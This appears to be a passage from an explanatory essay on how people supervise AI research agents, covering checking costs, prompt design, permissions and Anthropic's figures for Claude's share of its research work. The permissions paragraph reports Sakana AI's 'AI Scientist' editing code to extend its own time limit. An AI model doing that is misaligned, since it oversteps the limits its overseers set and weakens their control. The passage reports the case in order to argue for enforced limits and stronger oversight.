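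Checking every step of an AI's work is seldom realistic. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user would have had to read 7,230 words to check their work.

The biologists looked for a few signs that would expose a serious mistake. In a task about walking, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs should alternate, so if they didn't, something had already gone wrong. But if the agent confused two ways of numbering video frames, every label would shift by one frame and the plot would still look plausible.

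They also argued about how much of the method to include in the agent's written instructions, or prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and let it choose the method. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps and ready-made code. The project's supervisor worried that these additions could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would succeed because a scientist had already done the difficult part. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt and cost more to run with the maximal one.

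Permissions matter as much as instructions. A user can limit which folders an agent may open, how much computing time it may use and which actions need approval. These limits have to be enforced, because an agent may try to get around them. When the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist" in 2024, some experiments ran past a time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

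Passi and Singh studied one laboratory closely, so their evidence shows what can go wrong but not how often. They conclude that a user can't supervise an agent well unless its builder makes its work inspectable and her organisation gives her time, training and the authority to stop it. In a benefits office that used agents, the managers who wrote the agents' instructions and permissions would therefore have even more influence over claims than those who now set the threshold.

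### What Claude's supervisors decide

AI companies now have to make these choices about their own research. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision. That figure, for August, was up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic reported the figure itself and acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings, so the measurement is not independent.

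Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much the supervisors decide. A supervisor who chose the research question, set the computing budget and rejected a third of the results would have a great deal of influence without writing any code. Another might approve projects Claude had proposed, based on Claude's own summaries, and be in much the same position as the caseworker. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know who proposes the projects, how often supervisors stop or redirect the work, and how many planted errors they catch.
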